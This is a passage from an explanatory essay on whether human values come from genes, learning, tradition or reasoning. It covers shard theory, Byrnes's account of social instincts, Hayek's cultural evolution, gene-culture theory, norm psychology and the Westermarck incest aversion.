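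They then taught adults unfamiliar rules through examples of violations. When every example showed someone causing the forbidden outcome, participants tended to think that letting it happen was allowed. When the examples included someone who had let it happen, they took the rule to be broader.

In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) found that participants inferred the narrow rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. The size principle is too weak to explain this result, since one example in Maya's case would give odds of only 2.5 to 1. The participants must have expected rules to be narrow before they saw any examples, and that expectation could be innate.

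Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn the expectation too. They borrow the philosopher Nelson Goodman's idea of an overhypothesis, a belief about a whole class of cases. Imagine that every marble you draw from one bag is red, every marble from a second is blue, and every marble from a third is green. If the first marble from a fourth bag is yellow, it is reasonable to expect the rest to be yellow, because the earlier bags support the overhypothesis that each bag contains one color. Similarly, someone who has learned hundreds of rules against doing things will expect the next rule to be of the same kind. In the experiments, people who had first learned rules that forbade an outcome however it came about were more likely to interpret a new rule that way.

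This shows that experience can change the expectation, but experience might change an innate expectation too. The participants were adults, so the experiments can't show where their original expectation came from. A better test would compare children from households with different rules. If the expectation is learned, children whose parents often scold them for what they let happen should be slower to assume that rules forbid only acts.

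In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols applies similar reasoning to the principle that anything not forbidden is allowed. People who learn a set of prohibitions tend to assume that an unmentioned act is permitted, while people who learn a set of permissions tend to assume that it is forbidden. If the principle were a fixed part of an innate grammar, it should not matter so much which kind of rule people learned.

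Nichols has a good reply to the claim that children could not learn these distinctions, but he assumes that they already have several other abilities. Maya can compare the two rules only if she can already tell making a mess from leaving one. To learn a rule about intended harm, she would have to recognize intentions. She must also be looking for rules. Some of these abilities may be innate, even if they aren't specifically moral.

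The same calculation would work for a rule that Maya considers silly. It explains how she learns what a rule forbids, but not why she would mind breaking it. In *Is morality innate*, Prinz (2007) finds the evidence for innate morality unpersuasive and argues that discipline teaches children to connect certain acts with feelings such as guilt and anger. This explains more of how a rule becomes a value, but it depends on children already having those feelings.

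### Can genes make people fear death?

The argument that the genome is too limited comes from researchers, including Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes, who asked how people get their values because they hope to give AI systems good ones. *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Turner, 2022) begins with the fear of death. Natural selection would presumably favor people who feared death, but to produce that fear directly, genes would have to build a circuit that becomes active whenever a person thinks about death and then makes the person afraid.

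Turner argues that genes can't specify values that depend on learned concepts, such as death. People learn what death is, and the brain cells that represent the concept probably differ from one person to the next. Before birth, a child's brain contains no concept of death for an innate circuit to connect to, and no fixed place where the concept will later form. By the same reasoning, genes can't build circuits that detect whether someone is thinking about their family, cheating on a partner or talking to a person of higher status.

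Genes could still specify responses to what people see or feel, because the nerves that carry those signals grow in predictable places. Turner has no objection to an inherited circuit that detects cute faces from signals in the eye and makes looking at them rewarding. But being someone's daughter is not a visual pattern that such a circuit could detect.

Turner says that people blind from birth use some areas of the brain very differently from sighted people. This is a response to the possible objection that brains develop similarly enough for the idea of a person to form in roughly the same place in everyone. A circuit connected to the usual place would probably miss the idea in someone blind from birth. If people blind from birth care about others anyway, the circuit can't be what makes them care.

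Turner also thinks calling a behavior innate can end inquiry too early. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behavior, attributed chicks' pecking to instinct. Daniel Lehrman replied that research by Zing-Yang Kuo traced the pecking to movements that chicks begin making inside the egg. Even if every chick pecks, biologists still have to explain how the behavior develops.

These are arguments about what is plausible, not proofs, and Turner's confidence has changed. In August 2022 he put the chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at 3%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, after researchers found a way to control roughly where a learning network stores what it learns. He added that it wasn't clear whether genes do anything similar in the brain.

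A commenter on the essay objected more directly that merely thinking about a dangerous-looking man with a weapon can set off an inherited fear response. On this account, older parts of the brain control bodily reactions such as a racing heart, and newer parts learn partly by predicting those reactions. Turner replied by asking for evidence that this gives genes access to abstract ideas. The example shows that a thought can trigger an innate reaction, but people can see the man's appearance and the weapon, so it may not show that genes can access an abstract idea such as death.

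### Shard theory

If genes can't attach values to ideas directly, something else has to explain why people care about their friends and families. Pope and Turner propose shard theory, in which people inherit some fairly simple rewards, and everything else they value comes from learning what leads to those rewards. A shard is a learned influence on a person's decisions that becomes active in particular circumstances.

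*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research center where Turner was working, uses a friend's smile as an example. A girl tells a joke and her friend smiles, which she finds rewarding. Her brain then strengthens the thoughts that came just before the reward, such as the decision to visit her friend and the idea of telling a joke. Similar reinforcement made Maya more willing to share her crayons, but here it applies to thoughts as well as actions. After many such occasions, being near her friend or thinking about her brings up plans to spend time together.

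The theory could explain how learned concerns become final values. Because the reward strengthened the girl's thoughts about her friend, she comes to want her friend's company rather than the reward itself. Parents who provide for their children in a will may have come to care about them in the same way.

Because shards depend on circumstances, a man might be honest with his friends but not on his expense claims. ErisApprentice (2024) finds in *Shard Theory* that this emphasis on circumstances fits research on conditioning. For example, a rat that has stopped fearing a sound in one cage may fear it again in another. ErisApprentice's main criticism is that the theory leaves out "top-down" influences, which could make learning less tied to particular circumstances. If someone learns that a friend has been lying to her for years, she may immediately see every meeting with him differently, without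 relearning each case.

A shard is also narrower than a value in the usual sense, because a value applies across situations. Byrnes has complained that Pope and Turner use "values" for what he would call desires. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope attributed part of the difference to how people regard their own habits of thought. A programmer might happily take a pill that made her better at one programming language than another, but would refuse one that made her a worse person. Pope thinks people learn which of their inclinations to endorse partly from how others respond to them. He also thinks values affect which plans occur to people. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building will think of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that would throw her body clear.

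### The reply from evolutionary psychology

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory treats the mind too much like a blank slate. He cited many twin studies that found values moderately heritable, and traits that genes influence more in adulthood than in childhood. If genes supplied only a few simple rewards at birth and experience did the rest, he argued, their influence should shrink as people grow up.

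Miller also rejected the argument about access. Selection only has to favor variants that happen to build more useful brains, so genes never need access to anything in a finished brain. Biologists can't trace every step by which genes build a hand, but that doesn't mean genes can't build one. Evolution has also produced many defenses against death. For example, jumping spiders have extra eyes that help them detect threats from behind, and many prey animals have eyes on the sides of their heads.

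Pope was surprised that anyone took shard theory for a blank-slate theory. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the differences between people in a typical trait, including values. He said the theory concerns how genes influence values, not how much. Similarly, a chemist who works out which reactions are possible in a cell narrows down how the cell could work without denying that it does.

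Values can still be heritable if this answer is right, as with the tall boy who learned to care about winning on the basketball team. A girl who inherits a strong reaction to smiles will probably come to value her friends more than other children do, even with no innate circuit for the idea of friendship. Byrnes explains rising heritability in a similar way. A child whose temperament would make authoritarian ideas attractive can't adopt them until she encounters them, and she may not encounter them until she leaves a sheltered home.

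Miller and Turner were partly answering different questions about access. Miller was explaining why useful behavior evolves, and Turner was asking what genes build in each brain to produce it. Turner accepts that selection made people good at avoiding death. The spiders' eyes aren't evidence against his view, because they detect movement, not the idea of death.

Turner imagines frogs that learn to recognize a deadly current even though nothing they can see or feel reveals it. Evolution might be unable to make them avoid it, but biologists would probably not notice, because they would be studying the dangers that frogs do avoid. Examples of successful adaptation therefore can't settle the matter. But Turner's claim is also difficult to test, since an adaptation could be missing for many other reasons.

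### Crude cues and learned ideas

Byrnes had already written about Turner's problem in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. He accepts that learned ideas have no fixed place in the brain, but thinks genes can reach them indirectly. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a part that learns from experience, including the cortex, and a part with innate circuits, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a neuroscientist who had earlier proposed that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain calls Byrnes's work a remarkable synthesis.

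Byrnes explains the indirect route with the fear of spiders:

1. An innate circuit responds to a crude visual pattern, something small that skitters. It will sometimes respond to a harmless centipede and miss a venomous spider that is sitting still.
2. The circuit makes the person tense and turns their eyes and attention to the spider.
3. Another part of the brain learns which thoughts tend to accompany this reaction. Because the person is now thinking about the spider and not, say, about a singer they were daydreaming about, the reaction becomes linked to the idea of spiders.
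4. Later the idea alone is enough. If somebody says that there is a spider behind them, the person tenses up without having seen anything.

Genes don't need to specify where the idea of a spider will form, because the learning process finds it.

Experiments on monkeys support something like this. Rhesus monkeys raised in laboratories are usually not afraid of snakes. In the late 1980s Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed some of them videos of another monkey that seemed terrified of a toy snake, and showed others videos edited so that it seemed terrified of flowers. The first group came to fear snakes, but the second did not come to fear flowers. The monkeys needed experience to acquire the fear, but something they had inherited made it much easier to learn about snakes. Snakes, like spiders, have a distinctive look, so these experiments don't show that inheritance makes it easier to learn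 about more abstract ideas in the same way.

Byrnes suggests that the crude cues for people include faces, voices and ways of walking. Once the brain has linked these to the idea of a person, just thinking about someone can set off innate social reactions. He proposes that the brain then briefly stops attending to its own body, so that innate circuits treat whatever feeling comes next as the other person's. One such circuit would make it pleasant to think that someone we like is happy, and painful to think that they are suffering. If a friend turns to a boy and smiles, the friend's pleasure is partly about the boy, so the same circuit would make it pleasant for him to be liked.

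This could explain how Ruth came to care about the old man next door, though Byrnes is much less sure of it than of the explanation for the fear of spiders. He calls the particular social circuits speculative and oversimplified. He also doesn't think every common fear has its own circuit, and doubts, for example, that people are born with a fear of death as such.

If Byrnes is broadly right, Turner's argument rules out less than it seems to. Genes can't specify the idea of a friend in advance, but they can make it very likely that children will form one and attach affection to it. Byrnes also thinks the innate part is more intricate than the word "crude" suggests. He guesses that describing it would take thousands of lines of computer code, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants.

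### How the two arguments bear on each other

Turner's argument also challenges Mikhail's. An innate moral grammar would have to respond to whether somebody intended harm, and harm and intention are the sort of abstract ideas that Turner thinks genes can't specify directly. If Mikhail is right, genes can specify at least two such ideas. A moral grammar could still develop if Turner is right, but only by an indirect route like the one Byrnes describes. Newborns' preference for balls that seem to help each other, if larger studies confirm it, might be an early step on such a route. Nearly every child could then come to distinguish intended from accidental harm without being taught the distinction and without genes specifying it in full.

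Neither argument shows that a single source is enough. A child with an innate moral grammar would still have to learn what counts as an insult or a theft where she lives. And even if genes can't directly attach a feeling to the idea of friendship, experience can't do it alone, because shard theory, like any account of learning from rewards, needs some rewards to start from.

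## How do accounts with several sources fit them together?

A child who inherits a few rewards and learns to value other things through them has values with at least two sources, inheritance and learning. Many writers accept something like this but disagree about how the sources combine. Two sources might produce different values, as when a man is generous to his friends by instinct and learns from custom to keep his word to strangers. One source might also extend the values another produced or affect which of them survive, or the two might keep changing each other.

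### Hayek's third source

Pugh divided values into inborn and learned ones. Hayek took this to mean that every value comes either from genes or from rational thought. In "The Three Sources of Human Values", the epilogue to Hayek's *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1982), he objects that this leaves out the most important source, which is tradition. He describes people as living under several layers of rules:

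- Instincts, which suited bands of 15 to 40 people who all knew one another. An example is the urge to share with those in need.
- Traditions, which people learn without having designed them and often without knowing what they are for. Examples are respect for private property and keeping contracts with strangers.
- A thin layer of rules that people adopted or changed deliberately, for purposes they understood.

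Suppose a villager lends grain to a stranger at interest. He does it only for profit, and his neighbors think it shameful. But lending helps the village through bad harvests, so the village prospers, grows and attracts outsiders. The custom spreads, though it isn't instinctive and nobody planned it. Generations later, parents there teach their children that decent people repay their debts, and nobody remembers why the custom spread.

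Hayek thinks many traditions spread this way, and that they mostly restrain instinct. A merchant in a market economy may have to refuse a needy neighbor in order to serve thousands of customers he will never meet, and this feels wrong to people whose instincts evolved in small bands. Hayek explains the appeal of socialism as a revival of those instincts. But explaining why people want equality doesn't show that they are wrong to want it.

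### Objections to Hayek

Hayek never explained clearly how one group's customs replace another's. Steele (1987), in *Hayek's Theory of Cultural Group Selection*, finds three suggestions in his work and sees problems with all of them. The first is that successful groups have more children, but city dwellers have often had fewer children than country people. The second is that successful groups conquer others, but conquerors often adopt the culture of the conquered. For example, the grandchildren of the Scandinavians who conquered Normandy spoke only French. The third is that people imitate successful neighbors, but they then have to judge which customs brought the success, so the explanation again depends on reasoning. Counting the imitators as members of the successful group would not help because, as Langlois (2019) notes, it leaves very little of the idea of group selection.

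Perote-Peña (2025) replies in *F. A. Hayek's Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science* that current models of cultural evolution allow for all of these processes, and that different ones may have mattered at different times. That is reasonable, but a theory that allows for so many processes is hard to test.

If competition between culturally different groups shaped the norms of cooperation, people should cooperate more readily with outsiders whose culture resembles their own. Handley and Mathew (2020) tested this prediction in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*. They studied 759 people from nine clans in four herding peoples of Kenya and found that cultural similarity predicted cooperation between groups. But trade and intermarriage might also make groups both more alike and more friendly, without any group having displaced another.

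Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, accepts that cultural groups compete but doubts that people adopt their group's norms without question. People seem to evaluate norms and reshape them to suit their own interests, which gives reasoning a larger role than Hayek allowed.

Other critics reject Hayek's opposition between instinct and civilization. In Darwinian Conservatism's *The Freiburg Workshop (4)* (2013), the political scientist Larry Arnhart argues that people probably have an instinct for trade, since Hayek himself sometimes admitted that trade may be very old. Arnhart also endorses the economist Viktor Vanberg's suggestion that markets frustrate some human desires but satisfy others better than small groups can. Gaus (2021), in *The Rise of a Normative Species*, agrees with Hayek that the core of morality evolved among hunter-gatherers. But he thinks this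 core included a readiness to cooperate with anyone who cooperates in return, and impartial norms against bullying. Such norms can also cover strangers, so on this view evolved feelings about equality helped make large societies possible.

If Gaus is right, tradition has built on instinct at least as much as it has repressed instinct. Hayek's more basic point is that a custom can spread because of effects its followers have never noticed, and that a child who learns the custom may come to value it for its own sake. This point doesn't depend on group selection or on a conflict between tradition and instinct.

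### Genes and culture changing each other

Hayek thought that culture changes so fast that it overwhelms genetic evolution. In the gene-culture theory of Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, culture also affects which genes spread. The standard example is the ability to digest milk sugar, which most mammals lose after weaning. Among peoples who kept cattle or sheep, adults who retained this ability had an extra source of food and left more descendants, so the genes for it became common. Those genes gave no such advantage where nobody kept herds.

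Applied to values, the theory goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection favors people who learn well from others. They evolve biases about whom to copy, such as a tendency to follow the majority or people with prestige.
2. These biases affect which customs spread. If a respected hunter shares his meat, others copy him, and sharing becomes the norm.
3. People who break the norm lose allies and find it harder to marry.
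4. Over many generations, people whose temperaments make norms easy to learn and follow leave more descendants.
5. Those descendants take up norms more readily, so more demanding customs can spread.

*The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) uses mathematical models to study a loop of this kind. A leader whom others copy has more reason to cooperate than an ordinary person, because his example produces more cooperators around him. Prestige can therefore spread cooperation through culture, which may then favor genes that make prestigious people more generous.

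The punishment in step 3 takes effort and may provoke revenge, so it seems better to leave it to somebody else. Perote-Peña describes how conformity might solve this problem. If people copy the majority, a group in which most people already punish will stay that way, and its members can share the effort and risk.

Gene-culture theorists, unlike Hayek, need not suppose that instinct and tradition conflict. According to *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*, Boyd and Richerson thought in the 1970s that it was too early to conclude that they do, and set out to study how the two interact. In their theory, a genetic disposition may exist only because of an earlier custom. For example, a woman's discomfort at breaking a promise could be partly genetic, and the genes could have spread because her ancestors lived among people who shunned promise-breakers.

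The evidence that this loop shaped norm-following is much weaker than the evidence that it shaped milk digestion. Geneticists have identified variants that let adults digest milk and can trace their spread in ancient DNA, but nobody has found comparable variants for following norms. The models show only that the loop could have worked.

### An innate system for learning local norms

*A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012) proposes that people have two innate mechanisms for acquiring and following norms. The first detects signs of a norm in the surrounding community, infers what the norm requires and passes this to the second. The second stores the norm, detects violations, and makes people want to comply with the norm for its own sake and punish those who break it.

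Nichols's account of how Maya learns a household rule did not explain why she would mind breaking it. If Sripada and Stich are right, she inherits a tendency to mind breaking rules and learns the rule itself from her father.

This would explain why all societies have norms even though their content differs so much. Sripada and Stich contrast the Semai of Malaysia, who forbid even insults, with the Yanomamö of South America, who admire displays of fighting spirit. A comparison of moral norms in Chicago and the Indian city of Bhubaneswar found that most of the differences between the two cities' adults already existed among their seven-year-olds.

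The strongest evidence that people punish for its own sake comes from a 2002 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. Four players each got 20 units of money to keep or invest in a shared project, and every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each player. If everyone invested everything, each player finished with 80 × 0.4 = 32 units. If one player kept all his money while the others invested all of theirs, he finished with 20 + 60 × 0.4 = 44 units and they each finished with 24. After seeing what the others had contributed, players could pay 1 unit to take 3 away from someone else.

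The players were anonymous and joined a new group after every round, so punishing someone could not benefit the punisher later. Even so, 84.3% of the 240 participants punished at least once in six rounds, and about a third did so five times or more.

These participants were adults who had been learning norms all their lives, so the experiment can't show that the urge to punish is innate. Heyes (2023) challenges the belief that people inherit mental processes specifically for norms, and thinks general learning processes may explain much of how people deal with norms. Sripada and Stich point out that children get angry, without being told to, at someone who hits a baby, but children also see adults get angry at such things.

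Sripada and Stich doubt that any particular norm is innate, because even the most widespread ones have exceptions. They think inherited feelings affect norms by making some easier to remember and pass on. Nichols found evidence of this in etiquette manuals from sixteenth-century northern Europe. Rules against disgusting behavior were more likely than other rules to have survived to the present. Even if most children learn most rules accurately, a slight advantage can change a culture over several centuries.

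Reasoning plays a smaller part in their account. They doubt that it can discover a new moral principle from nothing, but it can reveal inconsistencies between the principles people hold. They also suspect that people keep "two sets of books": an argument may change someone's belief while their automatic reactions still follow the old norm. They admit there is little evidence for this, but it would explain why people who accept an argument often behave as they did before.

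### The expanding circle

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer gives reasoning a larger role. He starts with the altruism that kin selection and reciprocity would produce, which covers relatives and people likely to return a favor. In his account, when early humans began to argue about conduct, they had to justify their actions to the rest of the group. "It benefits me" would persuade nobody else, so they had to offer reasons that others could accept from their own positions. People who reason like this may notice that their group is only one among many, and that outsiders' interests are much like their own.

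Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because someone who starts reasoning to win an argument with a neighbor may be carried to conclusions they never meant to reach. Natural selection could have favored reasoning because it helped people find food or handle disputes, even though it also led some people to conclusions that didn't help them pass on their genes.

Ruth's story fits Singer's account well. But she could also have become consistent by caring less about her neighbor, so the account works only if the evolved concern is strong enough that people seldom choose to care less.

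The history is also less orderly than the escalator metaphor implies. Germany in the 1930s had some of the best universities in the world, yet the range of people whose interests counted there shrank terribly. If reasoning widens concern, something else must affect when it does.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that people evolved to respond to outsiders according to signs of threat. Earlier humans met some outsiders who were useful partners and others who brought disease or violence, so neither constant friendliness nor constant hostility would have served them well. Some water fleas develop in a similar way, growing protective spines if the water contains chemicals from predators. On their account, people who grow up amid infection, scarcity or attacks by other groups tend to develop a morality that favors insiders, and an inclusive morality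 becomes widespread only where such dangers are low.

On this account, biology supplies a flexible disposition, and institutions that provide safety and health influence how it develops. People who feel secure can then use their ability to reflect on their norms and extend them. The theory also explains why propagandists describe minorities as vermin or carriers of disease, since if people respond to signs of threat, they may respond to false signs as much as to real ones.

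The main weakness of Buchanan and Powell's account is that safe societies also tend to be richer and better educated, with more reliable courts, so it is hard to show that the absence of threat makes them inclusive. Safety also doesn't determine whom people will include. Many secure and prosperous people care about distant refugees but not about chickens, and Buchanan and Powell need culture and argument to explain that.

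### Emotions, norms and reasoning together

Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell combine most of these ideas in *A Better Ape* (2022). They argue that the human moral mind developed in stages. Our ape ancestors already had emotions such as sympathy and loyalty. Humans later added norms, which made cooperation more dependable. Language then let them reason together about which norms to keep. Each development changed the conditions in which the others evolved, and social institutions such as families and religions shaped all of them.

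Kumar and Campbell emphasize reasoning that compares cases. Somebody who condemns one act and accepts another has to find a morally relevant difference between them or change one of the judgments. This is close to what Ruth did, but Kumar and Campbell connect it more closely with feeling and social life. The change in attitudes toward gay people in many countries illustrates this. When more gay people came out, many others discovered that they already loved or trusted someone who was gay. A father who accepted his daughter's marriage to a man but condemned his son's might then look for a difference that justified this and find none. His affection would give him a reason to take the comparison seriously, and changing norms would make it easier to act on his conclusion.

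The account's breadth is also its weakness, because if emotions, norms, reasoning and institutions all affect one another, almost any moral change is consistent with it. To test it, researchers would need to predict which of them has to change first, or show that changing one without the others has little effect.

### How the sources connect

The accounts differ most clearly in what they imply would happen if one source were missing.

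| How the sources are related | Example | What would happen if one were missing |
|---|---|---|
| They supply different values | Hayek's instincts and traditions | Without tradition, people would still want to share with friends but would have no respect for contracts with strangers. |
| One supplies material that another extends | Singer's altruism and reasoning | Without reasoning, concern would stay narrow. Without altruism, reasoning would have no concern to widen. |
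| One filters another | Sripada and Stich's inherited feelings and local norms | Without disgust, societies would still have rules of etiquette, but different ones would survive. |
| They change one another | Gene-culture theory; Kumar and Campbell | Without culture, people would have evolved different dispositions, so even the inherited part would differ. |

Buchanan and Powell's account belongs in two rows. Social conditions filter an inherited set of possible responses, and reasoning extends whichever response develops.

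These relations can also hold over different timescales. Customs may change which genes are common over thousands of years. Within a single lifetime, a child's genes are fixed, and her temperament can only affect how she responds to existing customs.

### The aversion to incest

Incest shows that the sources of a single value can be related in several ways. Most people find the idea of sex with a brother or sister repellent, and nearly all societies forbid it.

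Natural selection would discourage inbreeding because some gene variants are harmless in a single copy but cause disease in a child who inherits two. Suppose a man carries one copy of such a variant, which is rare in the population. The chance that he passes it to both his son and his daughter is ½ × ½ = ¼. If both inherited it and had a child together, the chance that both passed it on would also be ¼. Overall, then, a child of the two siblings would have a 1 in 16 chance of the disease. For a child of two of his grandchildren who were first cousins, the chance would be 1 in 64.

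If Turner is right about learned concepts, genes probably can't specify the idea of a sister directly. In 1891 the anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people respond to a simpler cue, losing sexual interest in those they live closely with in early childhood. These are usually siblings, so testing the idea requires finding unrelated children who grew up together.

The best case comes from Taiwan, where well into the twentieth century many families adopted a small girl and brought her up to marry their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared thousands of these "minor marriages" with marriages in which the bride joined the family as an adult. The minor marriages were about three times as likely to end in divorce and produced considerably fewer children. The effect was strongest when the girl had arrived before she was about three. Resentment at being an adopted daughter might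 explain some of this, but it doesn't easily explain why the age of arrival mattered so much.

Evidence from Israel's kibbutzim is weaker. Children in these communal settlements spent their days, and often their nights, in small groups of the same age. In 1971 Joseph Shepher reported on 2,769 marriages among people who grew up this way and found none between partners who had spent all of their first six years in the same group. But each group offered few possible partners, and young people met many others during military service. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people from kibbutzim for a 2009 study, few described any aversion to their childhood companions. The Taiwanese couples are more informative because their families expected them to marry regardless of their feelings.

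Even if Westermarck was right, a personal aversion is not yet a moral value. A man may hate olives without thinking it wrong for others to eat them. James Frazer, another early anthropologist, also asked why any society would need a law against something nobody wanted to do.

A 2003 study by Debra Lieberman and colleagues found that people who had lived longer with a sibling of the other sex judged incest between other siblings more harshly. Personal disgust may therefore make people more willing to accept and teach a rule against incest, just as disgust seems to have helped some rules of etiquette survive. The rule would also restrain the few people who never developed the aversion, such as siblings who grew up apart.

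But the aversion doesn't determine what the rule will be. Sripada and Stich report good evidence that brothers and sisters married openly in Egypt under Roman rule. Taiwanese parents arranged minor marriages for generations despite the aversion, partly because an adopted girl cost less than an adult bride. The aversion helped end the practice, which declined quickly once young people could earn their own living and refuse.

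Tradition also explains how far the prohibition extends. In some societies a person must marry outside the tribe or clan. In parts of southern India, families have long encouraged a man to marry his mother's brother's daughter but treat his mother's sister's daughter as his sister. Many Arab families have preferred the father's brother's daughter. All three women are first cousins and normally share the same proportion of genes with the man, so genetic risk can't explain why they are treated differently. The medieval Catholic Church forbade marriage between relatives as distant as sixth cousins until 1215, when it limited the ban to third cousins and closer.

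Reasoning about harm can also change the rule. A 2013 study of births in the English city of Bradford found that having parents who were first cousins roughly doubled a baby's risk of a birth defect, from about 3% to 6%. The risk also roughly doubled for white British mothers over 34. Hardly anyone wants to stop those women from having children, so people who would ban cousin marriage because of the risk have to find a relevant difference between the two cases or reconsider the ban. Reasoning can extend the prohibition as well. A stepfather shares no genes with his stepdaughter, but many people who condemn a sexual relationship between them cite his power over her.

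| What needs explaining | Source that explains it best | Why the others fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Couples who grew up together in Taiwan had less successful marriages, though they weren't related | An inherited response to a childhood cue | Custom encouraged the marriages, and there was no risk from inbreeding to reason about. |
| A society may encourage marriage to one first cousin and forbid marriage to another | Tradition | Both cousins are equally closely related and bring the same genetic risk. |
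| People may change their minds about cousin marriage after comparing its risks with those of later motherhood | Reasoning | Neither their childhood nor the customs they grew up with have changed. |

Even here the sources overlap. People inherit the aversion, but childhood experience determines whom they feel it toward. People who reason about cousins start from a concern for children's health that they had before they looked at the figures. The students who condemned Julie and Mark may have drawn on some mix of an inherited aversion, a learned rule and a suspicion that somebody would get hurt, and the mix probably differed between students.

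## Why prefer a mixed account to a single source?

Explaining the incest prohibition seems to require several sources, but someone who thinks values have a single source could call it a special case. People who favor a mixed account of values in general have based their arguments on what each single source fails to explain, how people reason, and how genes and environment combine.

### What each source leaves unexplained

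Reasoning doesn't explain the concerns people start with. Ruth's argument about the clinic needed a concern for her neighbor that no step of the argument supplied. Unless something like Korsgaard's argument succeeds, all moral reasoning needs a starting concern of this kind.

The German mentoring trial is a problem for an account based only on biology. The researchers chose at random which families to offer a mentor, so the two groups of children should have had much the same genes on average. Yet the children offered a mentor became more prosocial. A defender of biology could reply that children inherit a tendency to become generous when adults are kind to them, which may well be true, but this makes the adults' kindness part of the explanation.

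The Taiwanese minor marriages are a problem for an account based only on learning. The girls who arrived youngest had the least successful marriages, though they should have adapted best to marrying the boys they grew up with if training were all that mattered.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, observes that people nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that being helped is a reason to help in return. If most people instead made the reverse judgments, for example that being helped is a reason to harm the helper, Street says that would be powerful evidence that natural selection had not greatly influenced values. A defender of learning can answer that any society that taught such judgments would have collapsed. But chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed or supported them, and they can't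 have learned this from human customs.

A gap in an explanation may close later. A worker bee's fatal sting was a puzzle for natural selection until Hamilton worked out kin selection. The mentoring trial and the Taiwanese marriages are better evidence for a mixed account than a gap is, because in each case something other than the favored source seems to have caused the difference.

These failures concern different values, though, so someone could hold that each value has just one source, with biology explaining the aversion to incest and upbringing explaining trust in strangers. That would be a mixed account of human values as a whole but not of any particular value. Also, when one source fails to explain a value, the cause could be something nobody has identified rather than one of the other two sources.

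### Reasoning by a subject's own standards

So far, it is unclear whether reasoning belongs in the mixed account. Genes and training might supply all human values, with people making up reasons afterwards, as Haidt thinks they usually do for moral judgments. William FitzPatrick argues against this view in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article (revised July 2025).

He begins with mathematics. Suppose a student believes there is a prime number between 5,000 and 10,000. When someone asks why, she cites a proof that there is always a prime between a whole number greater than 1 and its double. Normally this is enough to explain her belief. We would look for another cause only if we had a special reason to, such as learning that a hypnotist had planted the belief and that she had come up with the proof afterwards.

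FitzPatrick is developing an idea of Thomas Nagel's. In *Ethics as an Autonomous Theoretical Subject*, Nagel says that biology can teach us a great deal about ethics if ethics is just a pattern of behavior with some emotions attached. If ethics is an inquiry with its own standards of justification and criticism, a biological explanation of it will be much less useful, just as a biological explanation of physics would be. FitzPatrick's version of the argument goes roughly like this:

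1. In mathematics and science, people often believe things because they have found good reasons for them by the standards of the subject. Evolved instincts do not dictate their conclusions.
2. Anyone who denies this for every subject undermines biology too, because biologists would then believe in evolution for some cause other than the evidence.
3. A critic therefore has to make an exception for morals.
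4. There is no good ground for exempting morals entirely.
5. So people probably hold at least some of their moral beliefs because of the reasons they have found for them.

In support of step 4, FitzPatrick asks why human thought should be so inventive in quantum physics and music but stick to evolved patterns in morals. A person who learns that evolution has disposed her to favor her own group can also decide that this favoritism is unjustified and try to correct for it. Even Haidt accepts that people sometimes reason their way to a moral judgment, though he thinks this is rare outside philosophy.

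Moral reasoning can shape what people believe even if it is unreliable. Moral philosophers have nothing as good as proofs in mathematics or experiments in physics for settling their disputes, and this bears on how reliable their reasoning is. But unreliable reasoning can still produce beliefs. For example, an astrologer who works out from a birth chart that a client should avoid travel has reasoned badly, but the calculation still caused the belief.

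FitzPatrick also mentions moral beliefs that natural selection explains badly, such as the belief that people should stop having children. Such beliefs are good evidence against biology as the only source of values, but weaker evidence for reasoning, because people can take them from a tradition. The Shakers, a Christian sect that flourished in nineteenth-century America, required all members to be celibate, and many presumably accepted the rule because their preachers taught it.

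### Where the premises come from

The most serious reply to FitzPatrick is that moral reasoning needs premises. People accept those premises because they seem right, and evolution may have shaped what seems right. Street argues that a person can judge one value only by relying on others, so if evolution has influenced them all, reflection only checks some of these values against others.

Even concern for distant strangers, which some philosophers consider a pure product of reason, could have grown out of the indiscriminate sympathy that early humans may have evolved. If so, even good reasoning about it starts from a feeling that spread because of its effects on reproduction. FitzPatrick, who describes this possibility, answers that being able to tell such a story doesn't make it true. People may instead have found a good reason to think that suffering is bad.

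It is hard to see how an experiment could settle that disagreement, but it matters less than it seems to for the question of what causes people's values. Even in the evolutionary story, concern for everyone requires consistent reasoning as well as sympathy. Street says that a full explanation of people's values would have to mention the large influence of rational reflection. She and FitzPatrick therefore both hold mixed accounts, but they disagree about whether reasoning ever supplies the premises or only works on premises that have other causes.

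### Different explanations for different beliefs

FitzPatrick concludes that moral judgments need several kinds of explanation. People once offered many reasons for thinking that interracial marriage was wrong. He attributes the belief to prejudice, because those reasons have consistently failed under scrutiny and prejudice is a plausible alternative cause. He thinks reflection better explains the belief that people of all races are morally equal.

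That sorting seems right in these cases, but the method is risky. FitzPatrick has to decide which moral reasons are good before he can decide which beliefs came from reasoning, so the beliefs he credits to reflection may be the ones he shares. A safer test is whether a person's belief changes in response to reasons. If a man says he opposes interracial marriage because it harms the children, and he still opposes it after learning that it doesn't, the supposed harm was probably not why he opposed it.

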